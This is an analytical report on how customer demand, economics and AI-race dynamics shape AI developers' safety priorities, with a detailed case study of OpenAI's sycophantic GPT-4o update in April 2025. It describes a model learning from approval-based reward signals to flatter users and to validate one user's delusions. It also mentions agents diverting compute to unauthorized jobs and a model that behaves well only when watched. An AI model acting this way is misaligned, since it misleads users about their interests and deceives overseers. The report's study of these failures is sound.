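# Do customers shape AI developers' safety priorities?

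## Who uses AI products, who pays for them, and what counts as a safety priority

AI developers are companies that train AI models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the largest. All of them do safety work, which includes testing models for dangerous abilities, training them to refuse certain requests, and looking for harm once a product is on sale. No company can give every risk the same attention, so each has to choose which risks to prioritize. The question is how far those choices follow the interests of customers, most of whom have no technical training and never see the safety work.

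Customers shape some of AI developers' safety priorities. Their influence is easiest to see in how a chatbot treats its users, but it does not always make the product safer, because users can reward behaviour that is bad for them. For the gravest risks, such as help with building a biological weapon, evidence of customer influence is much weaker, and other pressures tend to explain developers' behaviour better.

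### The parties

Suppose a patient asks a hospital's chatbot whether she can combine two medicines. A developer trained the model behind the chatbot and sells access to it. A software firm that builds the model into its own product is a deployer. The hospital, which pays for the finished chatbot, is a business buyer. The patient is a lay user, meaning a person without technical training who uses an AI product, whether or not she pays for it. A third party is someone an AI system can harm who is neither its customer nor its user, such as a man in another city who loses power after criminals use the same model to plan an attack on the grid.

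Roles can overlap. A hospital whose own engineers build the chatbot is both deployer and business buyer. Whoever builds the chatbot, the patient did not pick the model, may not know who made it, and has no subscription to cancel. Her wishes reach the developer only if the hospital passes them on.

OpenAI was part of a chain of this kind in 2020, before ChatGPT existed, when its language model powered Replika, an app that let people create AI companions. Many users fell in love with their companions. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes what followed, drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote in forums that they needed their companions to manage depression and anxiety. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI,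 tested the model with questions about eating disorders and suicide and found that it sometimes gave detailed and disturbing guidance. Some colleagues shared her worry, while others thought adults should be free to do as they liked. OpenAI and Replika eventually parted ways, and in 2021 OpenAI barred outside companies from using its tools for adult content. The lay users, who were Replika's customers, wanted to keep what they had, and the objection came from OpenAI's own staff.

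### The size of the two markets

ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Infobae's *OpenAI facturó USD 10.000 millones en tres meses* (2026). OpenAI told investors in November 2026 that it had about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. Both figures are OpenAI's own counts. Users who don't pay still matter to the business because ChatGPT began carrying advertising this year and their usage counts toward the metrics OpenAI uses to judge its product.

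A growing share of OpenAI's revenue comes from businesses. The company took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that half came from business customers, Infobae reported. She also said that business sales had doubled since the previous quarter while consumer sales grew 20%, which implies that businesses provided a little under 40% of revenue in the second quarter. In August, she had told shareholders that businesses already brought in most of the revenue, although consumers had provided 60% at the start of the year, according to a CNBC report retold in 凤凰网's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026). The two statements don't quite match and both are company claims, so "about half" is the safe estimate.

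Anthropic relies more on businesses than OpenAI does. Its revenue for the same quarter was $16,956 million, an unaudited figure from its share-sale filing reported in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The two companies' totals are not comparable, since Anthropic counts sales made through cloud providers such as Amazon and OpenAI does not. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* reports that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay per use. Anthropic says pay-per-use revenue will remain "the substantial majority" of the total, as quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. The pay-per-use share only approximates the share from businesses, because individual programmers can also pay per use and companies can buy fixed subscriptions for their staff.

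Business customers include technical users as well as lay ones. Anthropic describes "non-technical teams" adopting its tools, but employers pay less than $75 a month on average for each enterprise-plan user who doesn't write code. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) takes that figure from the company's prospectus. Friar credited OpenAI's growth in business sales to programming and cybersecurity products as well as AI assistants. Lay users make up most of the audience, but a good part of the new revenue comes from professional programmers, so an AI company that responds to revenue may not be responding to the needs of office workers or patients.

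### Safety for the user and safety for everyone else

A safety priority here means a risk to which a developer gives money, staff, tests or the power to delay a release. Listing a risk does not make it a priority, because any company that sells shares has legal reasons to list whatever might go wrong. Risk factors fill 94 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus, according to *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026). A delay is better evidence of a priority, because the developer has to give something up. Anthropic disclosed in the same prospectus that it put off training a powerful new model over security concerns while racing to meet growing demand, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*.

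Safety priorities fall into two broad groups. Product safety means protecting users from harm caused by the product, such as false advice or emotional dependence. Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large harm, mostly to third parties, for example from weapons, cyberattacks or a loss of human control over AI systems.

Customers might care differently about the two groups of safeguards. ChatGPT can now alert parents if their child indicates a plan for self-harm, and a parent might choose one chatbot over another because of this feature. A guardrail that stops a model from helping to design a biological weapon, however, mostly protects people other than the customer. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, Anthropic's prospectus names this danger, along with cyberattacks, and says that the company uses strict guardrails and trusted-access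 programs to block misuse. The patient in the hospital will never ask for a pathogen, so she notices the guardrail only when it misfires and the chatbot declines a harmless question about how her infection spreads. Refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one is called over-refusal. Because nearly all of the guardrail's benefit goes to others, it is the sort of protection that economists have long expected markets to undersupply.

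The patient is indifferent only as a buyer. She may care a great deal about biological weapons as a citizen, but her use of the chatbot doesn't reflect that concern. Cybersecurity doesn't fit neatly into either group, since a company that buys AI tools can also become the target of an AI-assisted attack.

Some customers may well pay for some kinds of safety. In its prospectus, Anthropic says its Claude models appeal to businesses partly because it trains them to follow written rules on safety and honesty, according to Rijo. Anthropic has an interest in saying this, since a prospectus is meant to attract investors. The claim is believable for honesty, because a hospital has to answer for a chatbot that invents a dosage. It is much weaker evidence of demand for guardrails against helping with weapons.

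### Liking an answer and gaining from it

A user's preferences (what they choose or rate highly) usually match their interests (what makes them better off). People like correct answers, for example, and correct answers help them. Flattery is the standard case where the two conflict. Suppose a man shows a chatbot his plan for a restaurant and it calls the plan brilliant. He enjoys the reply, rates it well, and comes back the next day, so the product does well by every measure the developer collects. But he also puts his savings into a business that a candid friend would have talked him out of.

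Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' good. Training can cause it. Developers score a model's responses and use these scores, called reward signals, to make some kinds of response more likely than others. If the scores are based on what users liked, and users like praise, the model learns to praise them, as happened with an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model in April 2025.

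Rising usage is also poor evidence that users are doing well. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report on a month-long study in which OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily. The participants with the worst mental and social outcomes were, on average, those who used it most. The study doesn't settle whether heavy use contributed to those outcomes, since lonely or troubled people may simply turn to a chatbot more often.

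The harder problem is who decides what is in a user's interest, which OpenAI's staff disagreed about in the case of Replika. A developer that overrides users' preferences for their own good is claiming to know better than they do, and it needs to justify that claim when the users are adults who knowingly chose a companion app. The claim is stronger when users couldn't have known about the harm, or would reject the product if they learned how it worked. The restaurant owner, for example, wanted the praise for his plan to be deserved.

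### How customers and others reach a developer

The most familiar way for customers to put pressure on a developer is to leave. One lay user cancelling has no noticeable effect among 100 million subscribers, but a large business can have one on its own. Financial Express reports that five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, though none supplied more than a tenth. Muppidi and Hirsch note that many of Anthropic's customers can cut or cancel their spending at any time.

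Many customers could also switch to another developer. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) surveyed 100 executives at very large companies and found that 81% were testing or using three or more families of models, up from 68% less than a year before. Wang, Kahl and Xu work for an investment firm that owns part of OpenAI, their sample was not random, and they also say that the cost of switching is rising. So far, customers mostly have not left. Anthropic reports that for every $100 its customers spent a year ago, the same group now spends about $900, even after counting those who cut back or left.

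Users can also complain, but they may not complain about behaviour they like. In March 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders there received a run of odd emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it, and Jason Kwon, the company's strategy chief, later said that this was how the new behaviour came to their attention. The people who wrote were delighted, so a company that waited for complaints would have missed them.

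Users influence AI products through their ratings and usage without knowing it. A click on an approval button can become part of a reward signal. In an A/B test, the developer gives different users different versions of a product and compares how they respond, so their responses help decide whether a change is adopted. In early 2023, OpenAI hired an audience-measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who now runs the product, remembers the decision as controversial among staff. By April 2025, the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important metric.

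Business buyers can use contracts to influence AI developers, by asking for promises about data, security or liability before they sign. Individual users must either accept the standard terms or not use the product.

People other than customers can also press developers to address a risk. Families can sue, and by November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. Legislators can require developers to act on a risk, though the effect may be limited to that risk. In early 2025 OpenAI's investigators searched for child-exploitation material, as the law required, along with fraud and foreign influence operations, but they did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. Staff can object from inside, as Krueger did. Reporters can publicize harms, as the New York Times did when it found nearly 50 cases of people in mental-health crises during conversations with ChatGPT.

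A company's legal structure can also matter. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and a stated public purpose. The man who lost his electricity cannot cancel an account or rate answers, so anyone representing his interests would have to do so through one of these channels.

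### What would show that customers shaped a decision

Customers shaped a decision if the developer would have decided otherwise had they wanted something else. Nobody can rerun the year to check, so the evidence is indirect. Four things would count:

- The timing fits: customers' behaviour or demands changed first, and the decision followed.
- Internal records, such as memos, messages or the accounts of people in the room, give customers as a reason.
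- The developer reversed the decision when demand changed.
- No rival explanation, such as a lawsuit, a regulator, an incident, competition or the developer's own convictions, accounts for it better.

Timing is the weakest of these kinds of evidence, because other events in the same month could also explain a change. A developer may also act on what it expects customers to want before they ask, and only its internal records would show that. A reversal is stronger evidence because it comes closest to an experiment in which demand changes while everything else stays the same.

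The change in ChatGPT's manner after August 2025 does fairly well on all four. OpenAI had released a new default model, GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back on delusional thinking. Some users called it cold and said they had lost a friend. In October Turley told all employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to four people with access to the company's internal messages, and linked to a memo that set a target of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. That month Altman announced that ChatGPT could be a friend again. He gave a different reason, saying the company had been able to mitigate the serious mental-health problems and could relax its restrictions. That may be true, but users' complaints would still explain why OpenAI wanted to restore the warmth once it felt free to. Competition isn't a fully separate explanation either. Turley also wrote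 that the company faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen, but competition frightens a company because its users might leave.

By contrast, conviction, legal duty or fear of an incident would each explain Anthropic's postponed training run better than customer pressure would. Growing demand gave the company a commercial reason to train a more powerful model sooner, but it waited. However, a security failure would also have made Anthropic lose the trust of the businesses that supply most of its revenue, and it is hard to say how much that risk influenced the decision without the internal records.

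## What economic theory predicts about customers and safety

Economic theory predicts that companies have a financial reason to make a product safe when buyers can see a danger and would suffer from it. In *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), OpenAI gave the example of a car without working brakes, for which nobody would pay much. Brakes add more to the car's price than they cost to fit, so the carmaker fits them even if no law requires it.

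The argument fails when buyers can't see the danger. George Akerlof described an extreme case in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). Suppose half the used cars in a town are worth $10,000 and half are worth $4,000, and only the sellers know which are which. Buyers will offer about $7,000, the average value. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so mostly bad cars remain, and buyers lower their offers. Similarly, if customers can't tell a thoroughly tested AI model from a poorly tested one, a developer that pays for thorough testing earns nothing extra from it.

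Buyers may also know that a risk exists but misjudge its size. Michael Spence showed in 1977 that when buyers underestimate the chance of a product failing, companies make it less reliable than buyers would want if they knew the true risk. Carl Shapiro showed a few years later that reputation only partly solves the problem when people learn about quality after they buy. The slower they learn, the more a company gains by cutting quality while its good name lasts. A lawyer may discover within a day that a chatbot invented a court case, but someone who grows dependent on an AI companion may not notice for months, if ever.

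Even perfectly informed buyers won't pay to prevent harm to other people unless they are generous. Economists call such harm a negative externality. The harm from faulty brakes is partly an externality, because a car that can't stop endangers pedestrians as well as its driver.

### A safeguard that costs $1 and prevents $3 of harm

An invented example shows how these failures differ. A developer can add a safeguard to its chatbot that costs $1 per user a month and prevents $3 of expected harm (the size of the harm multiplied by its probability). Society gains $2 no matter who would have suffered the harm, but the developer's decision depends on who that is.

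Suppose $2 of the harm would fall on users and $1 on third parties. Users who fully understand their risk will pay up to $2 for the safeguard, so it sells, and third parties are protected for free. If users perceive only a quarter of their risk, they will pay at most 50 cents, so the safeguard doesn't sell, although they would be better off with it. If all $3 of the harm would fall on third parties, even well-informed users have no selfish reason to pay anything.

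Better information would lead users to pay for the safeguard when they misjudge their own risk, but not when the whole risk falls on others. Liability can help in both cases because it makes the developer pay for harm it causes. A developer that expected to pay for all $3 of harm would spend $1 on the safeguard to prevent it.

Partial liability can be enough to make the safeguard worth adding. Let L be the share of the harm the developer expects to pay for. The safeguard saves the developer 3L in damages, and users who perceive a quarter of their risk will still pay 0.5(1 − L) to avoid harm for which they expect no compensation. The safeguard is worth adding when 3L + 0.5(1 − L) is more than 1, so L must exceed one-fifth. When all the harm falls on third parties, users will pay nothing for the safeguard, and L must exceed one-third.

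Liability works less well against catastrophes, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose the $3 comes from a 1-in-10,000 chance each month of a $3 trillion disaster, divided among 100 million users. A developer worth $500 billion can lose only that much, so its expected loss is 50 cents per user a month. It would save money by leaving out the $1 safeguard, even if the courts never made a mistake.

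### Why AI may get too little safety

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, applied the economics of product safety to AI while working at OpenAI. They identified three outside incentives to make AI safe: market forces, liability law and regulation. They expected all three to be weaker for AI than for most other industries.

Market forces encourage safety when customers refuse to buy unsafe products, pay less for them, or stop trusting the company that sold them. Customers can only do these things if they know something about how safe the products are. Askell and her co-authors compared AI to aviation software, which passengers cannot inspect. Customers could learn from failures, but by then some people have been hurt, and a catastrophic failure may leave no chance to learn.

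Developers may not know how safe their own models are either. In Akerlof's used-car market, sellers know which cars are bad. AI models are hard to interpret, so an overconfident developer can sell a dangerous model in good faith. Better information for customers wouldn't solve this, since the developer has no accurate information to give.

Liability works poorly when harm is spread thinly or has many causes. For example, if AI-generated text makes people trust online sources less, nobody can easily show which company caused the loss. Askell and colleagues also noted that the victims are often not the buyers. A court might buy software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, but the defendants suffer if it is biased.

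Regulation can make up for weak markets and weak liability, but regulators need to understand the technology, and companies can move to countries with looser rules. There was very little AI regulation in 2019. This part of the argument is now the most out of date, because governments have since passed AI laws, including the European Union's AI Act.

The larger worry in the paper was that competition would weaken whatever incentives remained. Safety testing takes time, so if the first company to release a product wins the most customers, a company that cuts its testing gets ahead of its rivals, which gives them a reason to cut theirs too. They can all end up with riskier products and roughly the same places in the race. Drug companies also gain from being early, but regulation, liability and market forces together keep their safety standards from falling very far.

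Askell and colleagues noted that being first is not always an advantage, since latecomers can copy the leader's research and avoid its mistakes. To study a pessimistic case, they also assumed that companies care only about profit, though they did not believe this. Their argument gives reasons to expect underinvestment in safety but does not measure how large it is.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a study of insurance as a substitute for AI regulation, concludes that fierce competition should lead developers to spend considerable sums on preventing many kinds of accident, because safety is often hard to separate from quality. A chatbot that invents fewer facts is both safer and more useful, so a developer has to work on the problem to keep up with its rivals. But the study also finds that developers neglect catastrophic risks, and it cites reports that leading companies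 have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities.

### Customers in models of the AI race

Economists have recently built mathematical models of competition between AI developers. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as humans.

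In the model, each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises the firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting more into safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but means the firm reaches AGI later. Under the model's assumptions, being first is enormously valuable, and a catastrophe would hurt every firm, including those that had nothing to do with it.

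If the same total resources are divided among more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed as it tries to outpace the others, so the industry as a whole spends more on speed and less on safety. AGI then tends to arrive sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

In a large enough market, firms race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off on average. As Dziuda put it in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, firms would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not they were in the market, so they may as well take part and hope to win. This could explain why the head of an AI company would spend billions on the technology while calling for regulation, since a rule that binds every firm removes the fear of falling behind.

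When every firm gets more resources, AGI arrives sooner, regardless of the number of firms. If the market has fewer firms than the critical size, the extra money can make a catastrophe less likely, because firms spend some of it on safety. If the market has more firms than that, the extra money makes a catastrophe more likely.

Customers barely figure in this account. The paper's abstract doesn't mention them, and UChicago News mentions consumers only to say that competition often benefits them. The prize for being first presumably includes money from future customers, but the race as described has no customers who compare two firms' safety and buy from the more careful one. The model therefore shows what a race could do to safety if customers had no influence, but it isn't evidence that they have none.

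*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) leaves customers out of the firms' final payoff to isolate the incentive to go faster. Its model covers the period between AI that automates the engineering of AI systems and AI that outperforms the best human scientists in every field. Three racing developers get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximized their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to about 4%. These numbers describe a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose several other values himself.

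His model does show how customers could get in the way of safety, since serving them uses the same chips as research. At full speed, each developer uses half of its computing power to make models more capable and 5% for safety, which leaves 45% for customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a companion paper, considers where the chips for more safety research could come from. Customers in this model value both the amount of service and the quality of the AI, so they lose something whether the chips are taken from serving customers or from capability research. The first option reduces their service now, and the second delays the better service they would get from a finished system. In the baseline case, the second option harms customers less if finishing the system would improve their service by less than 34%.

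Customers have a larger role in *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), in which two firms choose whether to release an AI product now or test it for longer. The first to release wins a larger share of the market, partly because its users' prompts and corrections help it improve the product, and partly because switching to a rival later takes effort. Customers are therefore a large part of the reason to hurry, even if they care about safety, as long as they stay with the first good product they find.

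In the model of Choi and colleagues, competition can also make firms release too late. If the two firms' products are very similar and testing reveals little, each may wait for the other to release first and learn from what goes wrong. A premature release becomes more likely when the first-mover advantage is stronger or the products are more similar.

Their result on liability is that a single firm's decision about when to release matches society's interest when the firm bears the same share of the harm as it receives of the benefit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a release would bring the firm $10 in profit and its users $20 in benefits beyond what they pay. The firm gets a third of the total benefit, so it should pay for a third of the harm. If it had to pay for all the harm, it might hold back a product that would do more good than harm. This problem doesn't arise with the $1 safeguard,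 because the developer is only deciding whether to add protection to a product it already sells.

### Whether safety sells to businesses

A developer could escape the race, at least in part, if customers preferred safer products and could identify them. In the Fortune article *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, Kahn (2025) credited the company's focus on safety with helping it win over big business. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a podcast interview reported by Fortune (2026) that the company was under great commercial pressure and that its safety work made things "even harder for ourselves". Both can be true if some safety work attracts customers and some only costs money.

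*AI safety has 12 months left*, a 2026 forum post, argues that safety has failed as a selling point. It claims that users revolted against "overly preachy models" and that the developers that moved fastest captured the market. One reader rightly objected that the post used the word "safety" for several different things. A user who hates being lectured by a chatbot may still want correct medical advice from it, and her irritation doesn't show whether she would pay for protection against cyberattacks.

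A more basic reason to doubt that businesses will pay to reduce catastrophic risk is that everyone on Earth shares the benefit. If a bank pays more for a developer that is slightly less likely to cause a global disaster, it bears the whole extra cost but gets only a small part of the benefit. The bank's managers may worry a great deal about AI disasters and still decide that their choice of developer makes too little difference to justify the higher price. Most companies treat their greenhouse gas emissions in much the same way.

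Customers' generosity doesn't fully solve this problem. A bank that wanted to protect the world would want its supplier to publish its best safety techniques so that every developer could use them. But once rivals can copy a technique, it no longer gives customers a reason to prefer the developer that invented it. A developer that uses safety to attract customers therefore has a commercial reason to keep its best techniques secret.

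The best reply is that one technique can protect both the customer and the world. Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, and the agent starts diverting the company's computing power to unauthorized jobs. The company loses money, so it would pay for a model that doesn't do this. The same behaviour may also be an early sign of losing control of AI systems, so a developer that learned to prevent it to please its customers might also reduce a catastrophic risk.

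This reply is convincing only for dangers that also harm the customer. These include agents misusing the customer's computers and much of cybersecurity. A safeguard that stops strangers from designing a pathogen does very little for a customer such as a bank. A technique can also satisfy customers without removing the larger danger. If it teaches an agent to avoid unauthorized jobs only when someone is likely to notice, the customer's bills will look normal, but the catastrophic risk will remain.

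### Why incidents can raise safety spending

Suppose a developer cares only about profit and has $1 million left to spend. It expects to earn $1.2 million if it spends the money on safety, through satisfied customers and avoided lawsuits, and $1.5 million if it makes its models more capable. It will choose capability. Each additional million spent on either one usually earns less than the million before, so the developer's profit is highest when the last dollar spent on safety earns as much as the last dollar spent on capability.

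According to an argument that circulated among AI safety researchers in 2026, a visible incident, such as the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, makes customers more cautious and lawsuits and regulation more likely. Safety spending then earns more, so even a purely selfish developer does more of it. The effect could fade, because more safety work means fewer visible failures, which makes people worry less and weakens the commercial case for spending again.

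The argument implies that if charities and outside researchers pay for safety work that a developer would have found profitable anyway, the developer can spend less of its own money on it. Their work therefore makes more difference when it addresses risks that customers, courts and regulators do not yet see.

Economic theory also shows why customer pressure differs from commercial pressure in general. After an incident, a developer may spend more on safety because its customers threaten to leave, or because it fears a fine or a lawsuit from someone who never used the product. Both motives are commercial, but only the first shows that customers shaped the spending. Pressure from any source will focus on failures that people can see, so a model that behaved well whenever anyone was watching would produce no incidents and no pressure, even if it misbehaved at other times.

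In some models of the AI race, fear of a catastrophe doesn't slow developers at all. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), each firm's loss from a disaster is the same whether it releases its system or waits for a rival to do so. The loss therefore doesn't affect the firm's decision, however large it is. An incident that only convinced developers that AI was more dangerous would not slow the race. Losses specific to one firm, such as losing its customers or a lawsuit, can still affect its decision.

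These two arguments are compatible. After an incident, a developer could spend more on preventing embarrassing failures while still building more powerful models as fast as before. A larger safety budget is therefore weak evidence that the developer has become more cautious about catastrophic risk.

### Predictions that evidence can test

Economic theory predicts that customers will strongly influence developers' safety priorities for harms that customers notice and bear themselves, and will have less influence as a harm becomes harder to see or falls on someone else.

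| Kind of harm | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Users notice it and bear it, as with wrong answers to everyday questions | Developers reduce it without waiting for a law or a lawsuit | Developers ignore it while users leave because of it |
| Users bear it but misjudge it or enjoy its cause, as with flattery | Developers act late, usually after pressure from outside, and may lose usage when they do | Users abandon flattering products on their own |
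| A business buyer bears it, as with leaked data or unauthorized actions by an agent | Buyers ask about it and seek protection in their contracts | Buyers choose on price and performance alone |
| Third parties bear nearly all of it, as with help in making a biological weapon | Developers' effort follows laws, incidents and their own convictions more closely than it follows sales | Buyers switch developers or pay more to get stronger safeguards |

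Evidence that customers regularly paid for protection that went almost entirely to strangers would count against the theory. A developer that does more than its customers reward would not refute it, since laws and the developer's own convictions can also lead it to do so. The theory also predicts that telling users about a risk should change what they choose when they would suffer the harm themselves and the alternatives are affordable, but much less when the harm would fall on other people.

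## How user approval shaped GPT-4o in 2025

Flattery challenges the idea that customers make products safer, because users tend to enjoy it. The best-documented example is GPT-4o, which launched in ChatGPT in May 2024 and was the default model there until August 2025. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the model praise users so lavishly that the company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI published two explanations soon afterwards, and the New York Times later questioned OpenAI staff about the decision.

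### How OpenAI updated the model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updated GPT-4o. Engineers began with a base model already trained on a large body of text. They trained it to imitate ideal answers written by people or other models, a step called supervised fine-tuning. They then used reinforcement learning, scoring the model's answers to prompts with reward signals.

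OpenAI used several reward signals at once, based on whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, whether it followed the Model Spec (OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave), and whether users liked it. When these goals conflicted, the weight of each signal affected which ones the model favored. Engineers often tested many small changes separately, then combined them into one candidate model.

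A candidate then went through four kinds of check:

- **Offline evaluations** measured its performance on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, conversation and personality.
- **"Vibe checks"** were long conversations in which experienced staff judged how the model felt to use.
- **Safety evaluations** could block a launch, but those that could do so dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also tested answers about suicide and health. It used its tests for invented facts and deception mainly to track progress.
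- **A/B tests** gave the candidate to a small number of users and recorded their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers, and how much they used the product.

In April 2025, none of OpenAI's launch tests measured sycophancy, although the company's Model Spec included an instruction to avoid it. Sycophancy, unlike misuse, therefore could not delay a release.

### How approval can outweigh quality

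In the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It had a sensible reason, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A user asks about a business plan with a serious flaw. A candid answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 for quality and 0.9 for approval. If approval has weight *w* and quality has the remaining weight, 1 − *w*, the total scores are:

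- Candid answer: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w* = 0.8 − 0.3*w*
- Flattering answer: 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.6 + 0.3*w*

The candid and flattering answers score equally when *w*, the weight given to approval, is one-third. At a weight of 25%, the candid answer scores 0.725 and the flattering one 0.675. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68, so training pushes the model towards flattery.

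This can happen without anyone deciding to care less about quality. Suppose quality has 10 points of weight, and engineers test two changes that each add 3 points for approval. With either change alone, approval has 3 of 13 points, or 23%, and the candid answer still scores higher. With both changes, approval has 6 of 16 points, or 37.5%, and the flattering answer scores higher. Testing each change separately would miss the problem. OpenAI suspected something similar, although its changes also involved ChatGPT's memory and fresher data, so the real interaction was more complicated.

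The result also depends on how well the quality score detects flattery. If the flattering answer gets a quality score of 0.75 instead of 0.6, it ranks higher overall once approval has more than one-ninth of the weight. OpenAI did not disclose the real weights.

### The decision to launch

Engineers made many versions of the update and A/B tested the best few with users. A version known inside the company as HH won. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

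HH did less well in the "vibe check" by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. One member told the reporters that the team had found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. OpenAI launched HH anyway, completing the release on Friday, April 25.

OpenAI says it considered holding the update back because of its testers' doubts, but launched it "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model". It later said this was the wrong call.

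The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward signal because both measured nearly the same thing, users' approval. A model that has learned to win approval will do well on such a test. The expert testers applied a different standard, but they had only their impressions to weigh against the test's numbers.

Users began complaining as soon as everyone had the update. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT said it had potential. Other replies were more dangerous. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a user who reported having stopped taking medication and hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT said it was proud of the user for speaking the truth.

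Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, known as GG, which dated from late March. By Tuesday afternoon all free users had it back, according to a post by Altman that Fortune reported.

Two things may explain why users hated a model that other users had just preferred in a test. First, the complaints may have come from OpenAI's most vocal users, who may not have been typical. With 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, even a small unhappy minority is a lot of people. Second, a rating covers a single answer, and praise that is pleasant once can become irritating by the tenth time. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, supports the second explanation because it attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.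 Either explanation could be true even if the average user did not dislike HH, and OpenAI has not said whether the average user did.

### Where the two accounts differ

OpenAI and the New York Times agree that good results with users outweighed the testers' doubts. They differ on some of the details.

| Question | OpenAI's account | Hill and Valentino-DeVries | Basis of the newspaper's version |
|---|---|---|---|
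| Did staff identify the problem before launch? | Some testers thought the model felt slightly off, but hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy | Model Behavior objected to the excessive validation and opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy | One unnamed team member for the objection and three unnamed employees for the channel |
| What did the A/B test show? | Users liked the model | Users liked it and were more likely to return daily | Four unnamed employees |
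| What caused the flattery? | Probably several changes in combination, including the use of ratings | Too much weight on exchanges that users liked | No source named |
| What did OpenAI restore? | A version with more balanced responses | A version that was also too flattering | Altman's public post criticising "the last couple of" updates |

The first difference matters most. If staff had identified the flattery and managers overruled them, OpenAI knowingly accepted the risk, whereas if testers had only a vague sense that something was off, the launch looks more like an oversight. Both accounts could be accurate, because OpenAI also says it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. The Slack channel may have been part of those discussions rather than a formal test result.

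The second difference affects how commercial the decision looks. OpenAI says that A/B tests include "usage patterns", but does not say that users returning daily helped HH win. Four employees gave the same account, which is fairly good evidence that HH did better on this measure, but does not show how much the measure influenced the company's decision to launch.

Neither account names the person who approved the release. Georgetown Law listed this among its open questions in July 2025.

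### The flattery that remained

Going back to GG removed the crudest flattery but left a milder form. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions. GPT-4o remained the default model until August.

Customers therefore had very different effects on the two kinds of flattery. OpenAI withdrew HH after about four days, when people were sharing its answers as jokes. The milder flattery lasted more than four months. Economic theory would lead us to expect this difference, because someone who believes a chatbot's praise has no reason to complain about it.

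OpenAI had also been training GPT-4o on users' preferences well before April. According to the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day and asked which they preferred. Staff called this method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Prerelease versions that relied heavily on it showed little improvement on internal tests of science or reasoning. But GPT-4o did so well with users that engineers kept using the method, though some colleagues warned against overusing it.

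These details come from unnamed people who worked on training. If they are right, the thumbs-up data in April added to an already strong influence, which would help explain why GG was also too flattering.

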